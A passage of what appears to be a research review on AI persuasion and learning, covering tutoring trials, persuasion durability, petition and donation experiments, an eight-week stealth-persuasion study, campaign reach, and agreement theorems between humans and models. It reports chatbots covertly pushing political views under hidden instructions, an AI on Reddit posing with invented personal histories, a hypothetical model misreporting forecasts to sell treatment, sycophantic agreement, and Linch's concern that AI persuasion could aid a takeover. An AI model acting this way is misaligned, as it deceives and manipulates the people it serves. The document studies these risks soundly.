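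Rani and colleagues also removed the six of their 55 items that their AI had classified wrongly. This made the AI look more useful than it would be on ordinary news, and gave people little reason to distrust it. They spread the remaining 49 items over the three sessions, and their analysis adjusted for differences between people but not between items. If the fakes in the last session were harder to spot, the results would look like a loss of skill. Each person saw only four new items per session, so the decline amounts to about 0.6 fewer correct answers each.

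The sample is also small. Of 105 recruits, 28 dropped out and ten failed attention checks, leaving 67. These losses can't by themselves have produced the decline, because the same 67 people took every test, but those people may not be typical.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is stronger than the evidence for harm. If three sessions with a persuasive AI had taught people much about detecting fakes, they should have done better at the start of the last session, but the upper end of the interval is an improvement of less than 2 points.

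Rani and colleagues classified 27 per cent of participants as people who came to believe, over the month, that the AI was teaching them. One said they had learned from it to check whether other sites carried the same story. The classification is questionable because the paper quotes the same two comments from one participant as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

### Systems built to teach

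Rani and colleagues' chatbot was meant to get people to the right answer, whereas AI tutors are meant to help students find answers on their own later. Researchers have tested several of these tutors in randomised trials.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in Turkish high schools in which some students practised maths with ordinary GPT-4, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent worse in an exam everyone took unaided. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) notes that the hints largely removed this harm.

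*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) puts the effect on the exam at −0.19 standard deviations for ordinary GPT-4 and −0.01 for the version with hints. The hints removed the harm, but students who used them learned only about as much as those who had no AI.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports more encouraging results from a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. The pupils used a maths platform run by Eedi, an education company. When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform offered a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. LearnLM's instructions were to ask questions that would lead pupils to find their own mistakes. Human tutors checked each of its messages before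 sending it, and approved about three quarters with little or no change. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after each kind of help.

| Kind of help | Same question, second try | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4 | 56.2 |
| Human tutor | 91.2 | 60.7 |
| LearnLM, with human checks | 93.0 | 66.2 |

The second column is the better test of transfer, because pupils had to answer a new question alone. Human tutoring beat the hints by 26 points on the second try but by less than 5 on the next topic, so most of the immediate benefit didn't carry over to it. LearnLM still beat the hints by 10 points there. Its lead over human tutors was 5.5 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so the two may be equally good. The results don't show how LearnLM would do without supervision, although the tutors found only five factual errors in its 3,617 draft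 messages.

Other trials also favour AI tutors. Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that a purpose-built tutor taught university physics better than an active-learning class. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), British pupils revising for science exams with a tutor called Medly scored 2.56 marks (0.33 standard deviations) more than those who revised as usual. But 33 per cent of the comparison group and 28 per cent of the Medly group missed the final test, which could have biased the result in either direction.

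Averages over many trials hide large differences between them. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 trials of personalised learning aids based on language models and found an average benefit of 0.53 standard deviations. The true effect in a new trial would probably fall between −0.81 and 1.88 standard deviations, so a particular tool could do considerable harm or a great deal of good.

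### When an ordinary chatbot teaches

General-purpose chatbots can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. All could use the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use ChatGPT or other AI tools. Everyone then took a test without help. Those with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later their lead was 3.9 points, and they also wrote better essays without AI.

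This differs from the result with ordinary GPT-4 in Turkey, perhaps because the students used AI differently. Maths students can copy a solution without practising the method the exam will test. The students in Contractor and Reyes' study mostly asked for explanations of concepts, and they spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching.

The chat logs are consistent with this. Among the students who used AI, 61 per cent used it as a tutor, 9 per cent had it do the work for them, and most of the rest did both. In the first session, those who had it do the work handed in better essays than the students without AI, but they had no advantage when they wrote alone a week later. However, students chose how to use the AI, and the 9 per cent were only about seven people.

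### Asking before telling

In the more successful tutoring systems, students try a problem before getting help, and the AI asks questions or gives hints instead of the full answer. A chatbot that taught Maya about road charges this way might ask her what drivers would do if each trip cost £5. She would have to work out that some would take the bus and others would shop elsewhere before the chatbot showed her the traffic figures. She could later use the same reasoning on a town she had never heard of.

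Most of the trials compared whole systems, so they provide only indirect evidence for each of these features. The Turkish trial comes closest to isolating one, but teachers had written the hints, so the two versions of GPT-4 also differed in the quality of their material. Rani and colleagues found that people detected more fakes unaided when the AI had asked guiding questions. However, the correlation was 0.29 and only just significant, and the researchers tested 21 conversational strategies, so one such result could easily be due to chance.

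If these features help people learn, a developer who optimises for persuasion still has little reason to include them. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, chatbots that supplied many facts persuaded most, and those that drew out people's views before arguing persuaded least. Those chatbots had different aims from a tutor's, but the contrast suggests that rewarding belief change favours giving information over asking questions.

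Users may not want the questions either. Human tutors in the LearnLM trial edited the AI's messages most often to change the pace, because pupils who had found the answer became frustrated when the AI kept asking how they got it. A company that judged its AI tutor by how much students liked it, or by how well they did with its help, might remove the questions that help them most later.

### Teaching people how the AI works

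People can also learn about the persuader instead of the subject. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLMimic, a 15-minute game in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers, and choose whichever of two replies a reward model would prefer. They also see how a model can pick up stereotypes and produce emotional or personalised appeals.

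The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then dealt with one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second tried to get money for no particular cause, and the third promoted certain hotels on a booking site. People who had played the game had 42 per cent lower odds of complying with the chatbot. If half of the video group had complied, for example, about 37 per cent of the game group would have. The interval runs from 4 to 65 per cent lower odds, so the true effect could be very small. Participants also knew that the money wasn't real.

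It is unclear why the game worked. Players rated their understanding of AI higher than the video group rated theirs, but this difference didn't explain their resistance. The game included lessons on persuasion, so it may have worked mainly by warning players about manipulation. If so, a few paragraphs on sales tactics might have worked as well.

People can also become more resistant to persuasion without getting better at judging which requests deserve a yes. The game made people less likely to give to the charity as well as to the chatbot that asked for money for nothing. Similarly, in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, distrust of ChatGPT made its accurate corrections less effective. Fan and colleagues see some signs of better judgement. Among the people who agreed to pay, those who had played the game pledged more to the charity and less to the other chatbot than those who had watched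 the video. But the game also affected who agreed to pay, so these groups may not be comparable.

Players found the hotel chatbot more truthful than the video group did. Fan and colleagues also consider this encouraging, because they had classed hotel recommendation as an ethical use of persuasion. It is less reassuring given their own analysis of the messages, which found that the hotel chatbot's most common tactic was biased information, followed by claims that rooms were scarce.

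## Do the effects last, change behaviour and occur in ordinary use?

Most of the experiments described so far measured opinions within minutes of a conversation that researchers paid people to have. A few teams have also gone back to participants months later, given them a real petition to sign or real money to give away, or added persuasion to everyday chatbot use. Most effects on opinion shrank a lot over time, and persuasion in everyday use had very little effect. But conversations got people to act, even when their opinions changed only a little.

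### What remains after weeks or months

The table shows how much of the original effect remained when researchers asked the same people again. The social media figures come from a side test in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The test compared a chatbot that argued social media is good for mental health with one that gave a balanced account.

| Persuader and topic | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left (per cent) |
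|---|---|---|
| AI, social media | 3 weeks | 58 |
| AI, British political issues (2025) | 1 month | 36–42 |
| AI, conspiracy theories | 2 months | nearly all |
| AI, social media | about 9 weeks | 16 |
| AI, British policies (2026) | 5–10 months | 14 |
| Human persuaders, British policies (2026) | 5–10 months | 5 |

In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 2,782 people, about two thirds of the original participants, rated the same policies again later. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is small enough to be chance. The AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points, which was still distinguishable from zero, and its lead over the humans had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

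The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. This comparison is imprecise, because the confidence intervals allow the AI to have kept about 3 to 26 per cent of its effect and the humans 0 to 26 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues might have expected the AI's effect to fade faster, since its long, rapid messages may have left people little time to think up objections, and attitudes formed with little thought tend to fade sooner.

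The effects probably don't fade at a constant rate. If 40 per cent of an effect remained after one month, and the same proportion survived each further month, only about 1 per cent would remain after five months (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14 per cent remained after at least five months. The 40 and 14 per cent figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the effect disappears within weeks and a small part lasts far longer.

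The effect on conspiracy beliefs was the most durable, with belief still about a fifth lower after two months. This may be because the chatbot answered the specific reasons people had given for believing the theory. Another possible reason is that people keep hearing new arguments about taxes and pensions in the news, but may hear few for a conspiracy theory they have stopped believing.

### Lasting opinions and lasting knowledge

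Whether a new opinion lasts doesn't prove whether someone has learned. Maya might still rate the road charge at 52 after ten months only because she told her friends she had come round to it and didn't want to backtrack. If her rating is back at 42, she may still remember the traffic figures perfectly but have lowered it because her mother now needs more lifts.

Learning also fades. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, the students with access to AI lost almost half their lead within a week, but they had still learned something. So people may have learned something from a conversation even if its effect on their opinions halves within a month.

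The follow-ups on British politics measured only people's opinions, so they can't distinguish between these cases. The conspiracy experiments come closer to doing so, because nearly all the theories were false. People who still doubted them after two months had kept a more accurate belief, whether or not they remembered the reasons for it.

The social media test included a factual question about whether scientists agree that social media harms mental health. The one-sided chatbot reduced agreement that they do by 0.19 standard deviations, and the difference was still about 0.1 eight weeks later. If the research is mixed, as the balanced chatbot's instructions described it, the one-sided chatbot moved people towards a true belief about scientific opinion, even though it had instructions not to mention the harms unless users raised them.

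### Signing petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments by Hackenburg, Luke Hewitt and colleagues with 14,779 people in the United Kingdom. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a chatbot that tried to get them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group chatted about a neutral topic. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they completed every step.

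The conversations increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people also gave about 8p more of a bonus to the organisation behind the petition, and the share who stayed with it when they could switch their donation to another charity was 11.3 percentage points higher.

The conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few data points, these figures are very uncertain. A standard approximation gives 95 per cent intervals of about −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8, so the experiments could have missed a fairly strong relationship. The correlations also compare averages,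 so the people whose opinions changed may still have been the most likely to sign.

The randomly assigned prompts provide better evidence that what changes attitudes most is not necessarily what changes actions most. In the first experiment, a prompt to provide facts about the issue increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it increased signing no more than the other prompts did (12 points compared with 13). In the second experiment, the same prompt was among the best of the eight strategies at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures.

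The conditions in which people said they had learned most also changed their attitudes most, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. How much they said they had learned had no clear relationship with signing (−0.15 and −0.16). A chatbot that users call informative has therefore probably changed their opinions, but their ratings are a poor guide to what they will do.

### If facts don't move people to act, what does?

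Two of the more effective strategies focused on the act of signing. Getting people to plan when and how they would act increased signatures by 21.2 points, and making a small request before a larger one increased them by 20.6. A chatbot that could combine all the strategies increased signatures the most, by 23.7 points.

But even the least effective strategy had an effect of 16.2 points, so what the strategies had in common probably mattered more than their differences. In each one, a chatbot spent several minutes encouraging someone to sign, just before the researchers asked whether they wanted to. The control group got the same question without any encouragement. A comparison group whose chatbot asked for a signature without giving reasons would show the effect of the request alone.

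The chatbots also seem to have changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and to have increased signing mainly among those who already did. This analysis was exploratory, but it could explain why facts changed attitudes more than behaviour. If Maya's neighbour already favours the road charge, another traffic figure will hardly change his opinion. A link to the petition and a request to sign it today might still get him to act, but an experiment that measured only attitudes would miss that effect.

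In the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each of 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser increased the average donation by 6.6p, and talking to Claude increased it by 21.3p. Claude got more people to give something, and those who gave donated more.

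Claude had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve, so information may help people act when it covers the results of acting and not just the issue. But Claude used no other strategy in this experiment, so we can't tell how much these facts contributed. People also rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasion methods the researchers asked about, with the largest gap for helping them plan what to do. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

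Linch argues that the donation study overstates its result, because people were giving away only fractions of a pound and might behave differently with larger sums. Money that a researcher has just handed you is also easier to give away. About 4.5 months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1, and the earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how much they donated. A short-lived effect can still be important, because a donation or a petition signature still counts if the person later loses interest.

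### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had a hidden aim

All these experiments tested overt persuasion, in which people had a conversation devoted to the cause or policy. Stealth persuasion happens during conversations about something else. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built their own chatbot service to test it in everyday use. The service had web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if users preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota by email.

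After participants had used the service for about four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For 1,422 people, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. The chatbot was to make the argument in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. For example, someone who opposed the idea and asked for help with a household budget might read that a guaranteed monthly payment would make such budgets easier to balance.

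Another 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks. The remaining 632 did the same, then had one overtly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

They chose basic income because it should be an easy subject for stealth persuasion. Many Americans probably have no firm opinion on it, and an AI can bring it up naturally when answering questions about jobs, money and automation.

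Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side, with an interval from zero to 0.069. One overt conversation moved them by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. When the researchers counted people as either supporting or not supporting payments of $1,500 a month, the stealth effect was 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the overt effect was 21 points. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the stealth effect was growing.

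Some participants noticed the attempt to persuade them. Compared with users of the ordinary chatbot, people in the stealth group were about 0.12 standard deviations more likely to call the service biased and 0.13 more likely to say it was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they sent about as many messages during the experiment.

The side test on social media had a larger effect. In the weeks before the main experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to be either one-sided or balanced. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. The researchers had not preregistered this test, but it suggests that hidden instructions can influence people when the subject is certain to come up.

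### Few openings and weak messages

Velez and colleagues found evidence that stealth persuasion failed both because too few people encountered the arguments and because the arguments had little effect on those who did.

The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to just a third of the group. The researchers then added an economic news story and economic topic suggestions to the service for all participants. By the end, 60 per cent of the stealth group had seen at least one mention.

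A mention didn't always argue for the intended side. Among people who took the final survey, the hidden instruction increased the share who had seen at least one argument for that side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this share gives an estimate for the people the arguments reached:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This assumes that the instruction influenced people only through conversations where the chatbot argued for the intended side. The result is only about a fifth of what it should be if low exposure were the whole explanation, which is close to 0.36. Low exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap between stealth and overt persuasion, and the arguments' weaker effect on the people they did reach accounts for a factor of about five.

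Stealth arguments were probably weaker partly because they were shorter. The sentences naming basic income totalled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. The stealth effect also had more time to fade, because people might have read the arguments weeks before the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the overt effect immediately. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure. These people were not a random group, but the difference fits the rapid early fading found in other studies. Some of the overt effect may also reflect politeness.

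More frequent exposure did not clearly make the AI more persuasive. The third of the stealth group whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings went on to have an average of 1.9 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.8 in the third with the fewest openings, but their views moved no further.

The models themselves could persuade people. In a separate experiment with paid survey volunteers, one overt conversation about basic income moved views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. Both effects are larger than the 0.36 among the registered voters. Survey volunteers may therefore be easier to persuade than other people, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

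A determined company could probably achieve more than this restrained instruction did by training a model to be more persuasive, having it raise politics more often, or choosing which sources it relies on. But such an effort can become conspicuous, as in May 2025, when xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by regularly comparing a chatbot's answers to the same questions. In some ways, their experiment may overstate the danger, because they paid people to keep chatting and added features that created more openings for persuasion. They expect stealth persuasion to have even less effect on divisive issues.

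### How far does AI persuasion reach?

People who doubt the real-world danger mostly accept the experimental results but question whether persuaders can get anyone's attention outside a paid survey. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and Tadepalli describes the experiments as "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have already agreed to read long messages.

Tadepalli points to the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it by Republicans, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because an advertisement can't answer a voter's objections. Polls are also too inaccurate to show whether AI changed the vote by a fraction of a point, or whether Republicans would have done worse without it.

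Text-message campaigns are a closer test. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns are trying AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. According to Tadepalli, only 1.7 per cent of the voters one campaign contacted replied to its chatbot, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

An invented example shows how much the reply rate matters. The number of votes a chatbot changes is roughly

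voters contacted × share who reply × share of those who change their vote × share of changes that last

Suppose that a month before an election, a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 1.7 per cent reply. The conversation changes the vote of 10 per cent of those who reply, and 40 per cent of the changes last until election day. The campaign gains 100,000 × 0.017 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 68 votes. If everyone took part, as in an experiment, it would gain 4,000. A chatbot that was twice as persuasive would gain 136 votes, but getting one voter in ten to reply would gain 400. Either could decide a very close local election. The gain could be smaller if most people who reply already support the candidate.

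The cost of reaching people also limits how much money AI can save. Simon cites an estimate that, with this cost included, persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a chatbot and about $100 with traditional campaigning. That saving is much smaller than the low price of generating text would suggest.

Attention is less of a problem when people bring up politics themselves. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) analysed 4.30 million publicly available conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9 per cent, including practical matters such as help with government forms. People asked for information, drafts or help with documents far more often than they expressed opinions. The conversations came from collections that are not representative of all users, and one collection consists of conversations that people chose to share publicly.

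Velez and colleagues report that Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from late September 2026. About 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation.

A small share of conversations can still involve many people. Someone who has ten conversations a week will have 100 over a ten-week campaign. If each had an independent 0.51 per cent chance of being about the election, about 40 per cent of such users would discuss it at least once. The actual share is probably much lower, because people interested in politics are likely to bring it up repeatedly. Even so, such low rates can be consistent with Luettgau and colleagues' estimate that 13 per cent of eligible British voters used a chatbot to inform their choice in 2024.

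Many of these users want information, so their situation is closer to the trials in which people researched political issues than to a typical persuasion experiment. What they learn will depend heavily on whether the answers are accurate and balanced. Their openness to persuasion is harder to judge, because people who discuss politics with chatbots are probably more politically engaged than average, and such people's views tend to be harder to change. Conversations can also change with events. Zu found that American users' political conversations became more opinionated, emotional and extreme after news organisations called the 2024 presidential election, though not much more frequent.

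Campaigns can also start conversations with voters. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots trained to sound like a candidate that text with thousands of voters at once and collect information on what each voter wants. Some people in the industry expect this to transform campaigning, while others think AI won't make political texts any less limited or annoying.

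Foreign influence operations have had little visible success either. Tadepalli notes that OpenAI's first report on such operations covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. But OpenAI can report only the operations it detects, and the more successful ones may be harder to find.

In a more concerning field experiment, described by Linch, researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, where it ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. Some of its accounts used invented personal histories, such as having worked as a trauma counsellor. AI can therefore persuade people outside a paid survey, and may do so partly through false claims about who is writing. But people who post on this forum are inviting others to change their minds, so the AI already had their attention.

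In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) agrees with the doubters that AI has so far had less visible influence than the experiments suggest, but expects this to change. Linch argues that AI could soon become much better than the best humans at manipulation and social influence, which could help it take control from people or spread false beliefs at a critical time. If AI also gets better at attracting attention, getting people to listen may no longer be the obstacle that Simon and Tadepalli describe. A company whose chatbot people use every day already has much of that attention. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the main constraints on such a company were that natural openings rarely arose and passing remarks had little effect.

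## Does the AI learn from the user as well?

Most persuasion experiments measure only how much the person's view changes. Yet users often know things that a chatbot doesn't. Suppose Maya knows that the bus company has just cancelled the route from her mother's street into town. The chatbot's forecast assumes that drivers can switch to the bus, so what she knows should change its forecast, just as its traffic figures should change hers.

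In mutual learning, both sides revise their beliefs in response to each other's evidence, and both become more accurate. As with a person's learning, the gain must outlast the exchange. A chatbot that agrees with whatever Maya says will become more accurate whenever she is right, but it hasn't responded to her evidence, because it would also have agreed if she had been wrong.

### What a chatbot can keep

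Training sets a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and these normally stay fixed while people use it. Maya's message about the bus can still affect later replies, because the software gives the model the conversation so far each time it writes one. A new conversation starts without that text, so her information lasts longer only if the product saves notes about her or the developer trains a later model on conversations like hers.

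| Where the information is | How long it lasts | Whose conversations it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the current conversation | Until the conversation ends or grows too long | This one |
| Stored memory | Until someone deletes it | Maya's later ones |
| Data for later training | As long as people use the resulting model | Everyone's |

Stored memory and later training don't necessarily preserve the evidence a user provides. A note that Maya opposes the road charge would help a chatbot agree with her next time, but would contain no information about buses. Training on thumbs-up ratings teaches a model which responses users liked, and those responses may not reflect what the users knew.

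### Why honest reasoners should agree

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that two people with the same prior can't hold different probabilities for an event if those probabilities are common knowledge. A prior is what someone believes before seeing any evidence. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

In Aumann's example, two people consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and estimates a 2/3 chance of heads on the next toss, while the other gets tails and estimates 1/3. When they tell each other their estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both change their estimates to 1/2.

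One exchange of estimates may not be enough to reach agreement. Suppose each person tosses the coin four times, and one gets three heads while the other gets one. Their estimates are again 2/3 and 1/3, but neither knows how many tosses the other made. An estimate of 2/3 could come from one toss that landed heads or from three heads in four tosses, so each may give more weight to their own evidence. Aumann's theorem implies that if they keep announcing revised estimates, they will eventually agree.

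That could take a very long time if they know a lot. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected to find that it did, but proved the opposite. If two people with a common prior take turns stating their estimates, they will be within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

1 / (δ · ε²)

messages, however much each of them knows. To come within 25 percentage points of each other with a probability of 75 per cent, they need at most 1 / (0.25 × 0.25²) = 64 messages. To come within 10 points with a probability of 90 per cent, they need at most 1,000.

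The limit exists because disagreement between such people is informative. As long as they are likely to differ by more than ε, each new estimate lowers the expected squared error by more than δ · ε². The error can't exceed 1 or fall below 0, so the disagreement has to end.

Real arguments are very different. Aaronson imagines Bob, who gives useful quantum computers a 5 per cent chance of existing by 2050, and Alice, who gives them 90 per cent. If both met the theorem's conditions, Alice should expect Bob's estimate after hearing hers to be 90 per cent on average, but few people start an argument with that expectation.

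Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Aaronson notes that two people who ignored all their evidence and both answered "one half" would agree before exchanging any messages. Even people who use their evidence well can agree too early. Suppose a disease occurs in every patient who has exactly one of two genetic markers and in no one else, and half of all patients have each marker, independently of the other. A doctor who knows only whether a patient has the first marker and a model that has data only on the second will both estimate a 50 per cent chance of disease. They agree immediately, although combining their data would have shown for certain whether the patient has the disease.

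### A doctor and a model

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic have a certain disease. A doctor checks each patient for tenderness, and a model analyses a blood test for a warning pattern, but neither has the other's evidence.

| Signs | Patients with the disease | Patients without it | Share with the disease (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenderness and warning pattern | 96 | 16 | 86 |
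| Tenderness only | 64 | 144 | 31 |
| Warning pattern only | 24 | 64 | 27 |
| Neither | 16 | 576 | 3 |

One patient has both signs. The doctor knows only about the tenderness, so she puts the chance of disease at 160 in 320, or 50 per cent. The model has only the blood test, so it puts the chance at 120 in 200, or 60 per cent. It would have given 10 per cent without the warning pattern, so when she reads "60 per cent" she knows the pattern is present and raises her estimate to 86 per cent. The model infers from her new figure that the patient has tenderness, and also moves to 86 per cent.

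The doctor and the model both finish with higher estimates than either began with, which wouldn't happen if they had split the difference or if one had deferred to the other. Across all 1,000 patients, the average squared error falls from 0.118 for the doctor alone and 0.120 for the model alone to 0.091 after they talk.

In this example, both sides have the whole table as their common prior, but a real doctor and model have no such table. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior with a weaker condition called conversation calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 60 per cent chance happen 60 per cent of the time. Conversation calibration requires this to hold for each combination of a forecast and the other side's previous forecast. For example, among patients for whom the doctor forecasts 86 per cent just after the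 model forecasts 60, 86 per cent should have the disease.

If both sides meet this condition over enough cases, they come within ε of each other in at most 1 / (ε² · δ) rounds in all but a fraction δ of cases, which matches Aaronson's bound. In those cases, their final forecasts have a lower squared error than either side's first ones. If the doctor names only the treatment she considers best, without stating probabilities, the limit is 1 / (ε · δ) rounds, but ε then measures how much worse each side thinks the other's choice is. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the limit is 100 rounds instead of 1,000.

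Collina and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that turns any predictive model into one that approximately meets the condition, whoever it talks to. The procedure uses past outcomes to correct later forecasts, so the system carries information from one patient to the next. But the guarantee depends on the doctor being calibrated too, and the paper doesn't test whether real doctors are. Someone must also find out which patients had the disease. Maya's overall support for the road charge has no such outcome to check against, although a traffic forecast would.

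Agreement may also leave some information unused, as in the example of the two markers. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) points out that the original result doesn't address how well the two sides combine what they know, and extends the result to cover this.

### When one side only wants to persuade

Aumann's theorem applies if the two people "tell each other their posteriors and trust each other". A posterior is a belief held after seeing the evidence. A system rewarded for changing the other person's belief has an incentive to misreport its own posterior.

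Suppose the maker of the clinic's model also sells the treatment, and has trained it to raise the doctor's estimates. The model now outputs 60 per cent for every patient, whatever the blood test result. If the doctor still trusts it, she will estimate 86 per cent for everyone with tenderness, although only half of them have the disease. Her average squared error rises from 0.118 to 0.190. Her error would be lower, at 0.160, if she ignored all the signs and gave every patient a 20 per cent chance.

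The model gives all 1,000 patients a 60 per cent chance of having the disease. It learns nothing from the user, because its forecast wouldn't change whatever she told it. If she realises this, she will ignore the forecast, as a judge would ignore a prosecutor who calls every defendant guilty. The model is also badly calibrated, since only 20 per cent of the patients have the disease. Anyone who kept records of the outcomes would discover this, but a persuasive chatbot's users rarely have such records.

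A model rewarded for pleasing the doctor would fail differently. If she first gave an estimate of 50 per cent, the model would give 50 per cent too. Their estimates would match immediately, and she would never learn what the blood test showed.

### A chatbot that moved towards its users

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured how both the person and the chatbot changed during a debate. They gave each of 266 Americans one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. They instructed GPT-4o to argue against the participant's view in a debate lasting at least ten minutes. A personalised version also received details such as the participant's age, education, attitude to AI and reasons for their view. A control group instead read a single statement against their view and could search the web.

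People rated their agreement before and after the conversation. The researchers took the chatbot's starting position from its instructions, then asked it for a rating at the end, with the conversation still in its prompt. The table gives the average size of the change, in either direction, on a five-point scale.

| Group | People's change | Chatbot's change |
|---|---|---|
| Static statement | 0.75 | – |
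| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People who debated a chatbot changed their ratings only slightly more than those who read a statement, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The chatbot shifted its position more than they did, usually towards neutral rather than all the way to the participant's side. In 89 of the 166 debates, the gap between the two closed mainly because the chatbot moved, and in 36 mainly because the person did.

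Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation increased the changes on both sides, but it added only 0.06 points for people and 0.29 for the chatbot. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that even the 0.29 could be due to chance.

The chatbot's shift is hard to interpret because its starting position was assigned. GPT-4o might give a balanced answer on most of these topics without being told which side to take, so it may have drifted back towards that answer as the conversation went on, whatever the participant wrote. To check this, the researchers could have assigned the chatbot the same position, had it chat about something unrelated, and then asked for its rating. The control group doesn't provide that comparison because it had no conversation with a chatbot.

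Jiang and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to label which messages came just before a change in the chatbot's position. About 40 per cent of participants' emotional appeals did. For example, one person said that selling location data felt "dystopian", and the chatbot moved towards that person's view. The remark expresses a value but adds no new fact about location data. Personal stories also often preceded a change. One participant described doing more community service than anyone else in the class while taking college courses and playing two sports, which is some evidence, though weak, that busy students can find the time. Because the topics have no agreed right answers, the experiment can't show which of the chatbot's changes were justified.

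Jiang and colleagues report that participants also underestimated how much the gap had closed. If Maya doesn't notice that a chatbot has moved towards her view, she may take its eventual agreement as independent support.

The experiment didn't test whether the chatbot's changes outlasted the conversation. Jiang and colleagues warn that groups of users could gradually steer a model across many sessions, as if they were supplying training data. That could happen only through stored memory or later training, and it would be learning only if what the users supplied was true.

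### Evidence or giving way?

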